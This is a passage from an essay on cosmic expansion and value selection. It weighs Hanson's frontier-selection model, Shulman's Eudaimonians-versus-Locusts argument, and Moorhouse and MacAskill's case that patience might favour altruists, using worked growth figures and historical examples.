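Neither faction has attacked or converted the other. The slower one has grown to about 66 million times its original size in 1,000 years, which is very good by ordinary standards. Its members may have nothing to complain about if they wanted only safe and happy lives for themselves, but if they cared about what happened everywhere, they have lost a great deal, because nearly everything now belongs to people with different values.

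But nobody could keep growing like this. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power. If that figure grew by 2 percent a year, people would need the entire output of the sun after about 1,500 years. After 3,000 years they would need more than a hundred times the output of all the stars in the Milky Way, but even travelling at the speed of light they could have reached only a small part of the galaxy.

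The space within reach grows much more slowly than this. A civilisation that expands at a steady speed in all directions fills eight times as much space after 2,000 years as after 1,000. To keep growing at 2 percent over the second thousand years, it would need about 485 million times as many resources. So once the nearby resources are in use, both factions have to slow down, and a gap of 0.2 percentage points can't keep compounding. From then on, success depends on reaching new stars first.

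Civilisations with different values may not differ much in how fast they expand. The physicist Jay Olson argued in 2018 that every advanced civilisation will quickly discover about the same practical speed limit, and that any civilisation that wants as many resources as possible will travel close to it. One reader of *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* similarly argued that, with good enough engines, slightly expansionist civilisations would spread at nearly the speed of light, and fanatical ones could hardly go any faster.

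### Borders, fixed values and the interior

The factions could also agree in advance who gets which stars. Each would then keep its share even if the other grew faster. Hanson rules this out by assumption, because he thinks property rights would be hard to enforce against probes that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. History gives him some support. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed to divide newly discovered lands between them, but England and France, which had not signed the treaty, later took much of North America. An agreement about space would have to cover everyone capable of leaving, even factions that formed after the others signed it.

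In a later paper about the space frontier, Hanson (2008) says the kinds of people who end up at the frontier will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. Genes cooperate within a body, and animals cooperate within a group, but biologists find little coordination on larger scales. Civilisations might coordinate more widely, since people have made and kept some treaties that cover nearly the whole world.

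Selection also requires variation. If the first colonists' values never changed, the most expansionist colonists might take over, but their descendants would be no more expansionist than they were. A reader of Buhler's first post pointed out that even the most expansionist of the first colonists might not be very expansionist. Values could be much easier to preserve in probes than in animals, because computers, unlike toads, can compare several copies of the same instructions and correct any errors.

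The number of generations also matters. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, notes that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so selection has many generations to work on. In the paper's own model, probes travel very long distances and there are only a few generations. Crossing the Milky Way in hops of 10 light-years would take about 10,000 generations, whereas a civilisation could send probes directly to thousands of other galaxies in one. Selection would have little chance to change values in so few generations, but the people who launched the probes would have a great deal of influence.

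Most people may never live near the frontier. If colonists have settled a sphere with a radius of 10,000 light-years, and the race takes place in its outermost 100 light-years, about 97 percent of the sphere's volume lies behind the race. In March 1998 Wei Dai asked Hanson on a mailing list whether the pressure would apply only at the borders. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for very long, but said someone would need to model it to find out. In his paper, colonists who have fallen behind hurry after the frontier because they still have their ancestors' preferences. He acknowledges that he hasn't modelled how those preferences might change, or whether colonies might coordinate.

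The reader who doubted that the first colonists would be very expansionist also thought that, if values did keep changing, the interior would then favour long-term survival and efficient use of materials. Life there might be more pleasant, but selection there doesn't favour moral truth either. A society could last for a billion years and use its materials very efficiently while treating some of its members terribly, if they couldn't rebel.

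### Expanding first and doing good later

People who want to do good may expand as fast as others, contrary to what the argument has assumed so far. Almost anyone with a long-term goal can use more resources, so people with very different values have a reason to settle as much space as possible first and decide what to do with it later. Buhler calls this convergent preemptive colonisation, and considers it a better reason to doubt that selection will be strong than the hope that civilisations will converge on moral truth.

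The researcher Carl Shulman made the argument in 2012 with two imaginary civilisations. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could behave almost exactly like the Locusts until they had reached the most distant galaxies they could, and only then start creating happy people. Their probes would need to carry extra instructions, but these might take up only a billionth of the data on board. He guessed that this would slow them down by about one part in a trillion.

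To see how much a small delay matters, suppose the two civilisations set out at the same time from stars 10 light-years apart, and each keeps whatever it reaches first. If the Eudaimonians are slower by a small fraction f, the Locusts eventually surround them, and the Eudaimonians keep a roughly spherical region. Its radius is about 5/f light-years, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

| How much slower the Eudaimonians are | Radius of the region they keep |
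|---|---|
| 1 percent | 500 light-years |
| One part in a million | 5 million light-years |
| One part in a trillion | 5 trillion light-years |

Because the universe is expanding, a probe leaving today could never reach a galaxy now more than about 16 billion light-years away. With a delay of one part in a trillion, the Locusts would run out of reachable galaxies long before surrounding anyone, and the Eudaimonians would get almost half of everything. With a delay of 1 percent, the Eudaimonians would get a small part of their own galaxy.

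How far apart the civilisations start matters just as much. If the two began 500 million light-years apart, even a 1 percent delay would leave the Eudaimonians with a large share. This fits Buhler's view that selection between civilisations is weaker than selection within one, where the competitors start close together.

Shulman's estimate is plausible for the Eudaimonians because they can postpone their goal. A happy person created in ten billion years may count for as much as one created tomorrow. But many moral views also forbid certain actions. If it is wrong to take a planet from the creatures who live there, or to build probes that suffer, the colonists can't wait until after the race to comply. Going around inhabited planets, or checking whether a control system can feel pain, might well slow them by more than one part in a trillion. Buhler's Danes have this kind of problem, which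 the Eudaimonians mostly avoid.

Another reader of *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* described a more extreme case, in which a civilisation can develop the most advanced technology only by creating computer programs that suffer. Civilisations that refuse to do this would never catch up with those that don't mind, or with those that mind but do it anyway. Nobody knows whether there are other ways to reach the same technology. If there are, civilisations that refuse could use one of those instead.

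The Eudaimonians would also have to remember their original purpose and act on it after billions of years of doing whatever the Locusts did. Hanson accepted that the strategy could work, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Error correction might preserve the instruction to create happy people, but someone would still have to write it correctly before the probes leave.

If Shulman is correct, expansion is compatible with many different values, including good ones. That is a reason to be less pessimistic than Buhler, but it gives true moral beliefs no advantage. A civilisation that wanted to fill the galaxy with statues of its founder could follow the same strategy as the Eudaimonians and would get about the same amount of space.

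### Whether patience favours altruists

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a more hopeful possibility, which they call "Long views win". People who care about others impartially have a reason to save more, since their savings can grow and help more people later. They might also choose to have more children. Altruists could then come to control most of the world's resources without persuading or defeating anyone.

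Patient people can come to own most wealth quickly. Suppose that investments earn 5 percent a year, compounded continuously, and that patient people reinvest all their earnings while everyone else spends half of theirs. If patient people start with 1 percent of all wealth, they will have about 60 percent of it after 200 years.

Benjamin Franklin tried something like this. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia for loans to young craftsmen, and asked that part of the money keep growing for 200 years. By 1990 the two funds held about $6.5 million between them, which was a good return on £2,000 but far too little to give the funds control of either city.

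Moorhouse and MacAskill don't think that patience would lead people to pursue what is good. People can be patient for selfish reasons, perhaps because they expect to live for thousands of years, or for the sake of a mistaken ideology. Rich people in medieval England left land to pay for priests to say masses for their souls for ever. They were even more patient than Franklin, but the masses did them no good if there is no purgatory.

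Hanson calculates from his model that colonists in a steadily moving wave would have infinite patience for any investment whose returns kept up with the wave. Selection would make them extremely patient only about having descendants near the frontier.

So patience can help people with correct moral views gain resources, but it helps other patient people just as much. If people with the right values start with a tenth of patient people's wealth, and all patient people save equally, they will still hold a tenth of it when patient people own nearly everything. If patient people began with 1 percent of all wealth and everyone else was mistaken, the share held by people with the right values would have grown about a hundredfold, from 0.1 percent to nearly 10 percent. But about nine tenths of resources would still serve the wrong goals. And if correct moral views put more limits on how people can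 make money, their holders might end up with less than a tenth.

The altruists may also not have enough time. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if people make the most important decisions soon, and those decisions last, differences in saving will act too slowly to have much effect. Savers also depend on others to leave their savings alone. In 1547 an act of Parliament dissolved the foundations that paid for masses for the dead, and the Crown took their property. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that it might even be right to care less about the distant future, in which case selection for patience would favour a moral mistake.

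### When a shared moral view is not enough

Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that even if almost everyone had the same moral view, humanity might never really choose its future. The future could instead be the outcome of evolutionary forces that nobody had decided to accept. So even if nearly everyone held the correct moral view and wanted to act on it, the values that competition favours might still win.

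Suppose that 99.9 percent of a civilisation's resources belong to people who decide that they have expanded enough and should now live well on what they have. The other 0.1 percent belongs to people who disagree and keep increasing their holdings by 2 percent a year. If there is still room to expand, the dissenters will own half of everything after about 345 years. The majority might see this coming and start expanding again, although none of them wanted to. They would then be in a similar position to the Yanomamö warriors who were tired of fighting but couldn't trust their neighbours to stop.

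To stop expansion, the majority would need to restrain the dissenters, including any who had already left for other stars. Laws and treaties might be enough while everybody lives in one solar system. Enforcement gets harder after that, because a message to a colony 1,000 light-years away takes 1,000 years to arrive, and the colonists may not obey it. Bostrom's single power would have to settle the rules before the first ships left, and perhaps build them into the ships. A power able to do that could protect a moral view from competition for a very long time, even if the view was mistaken.
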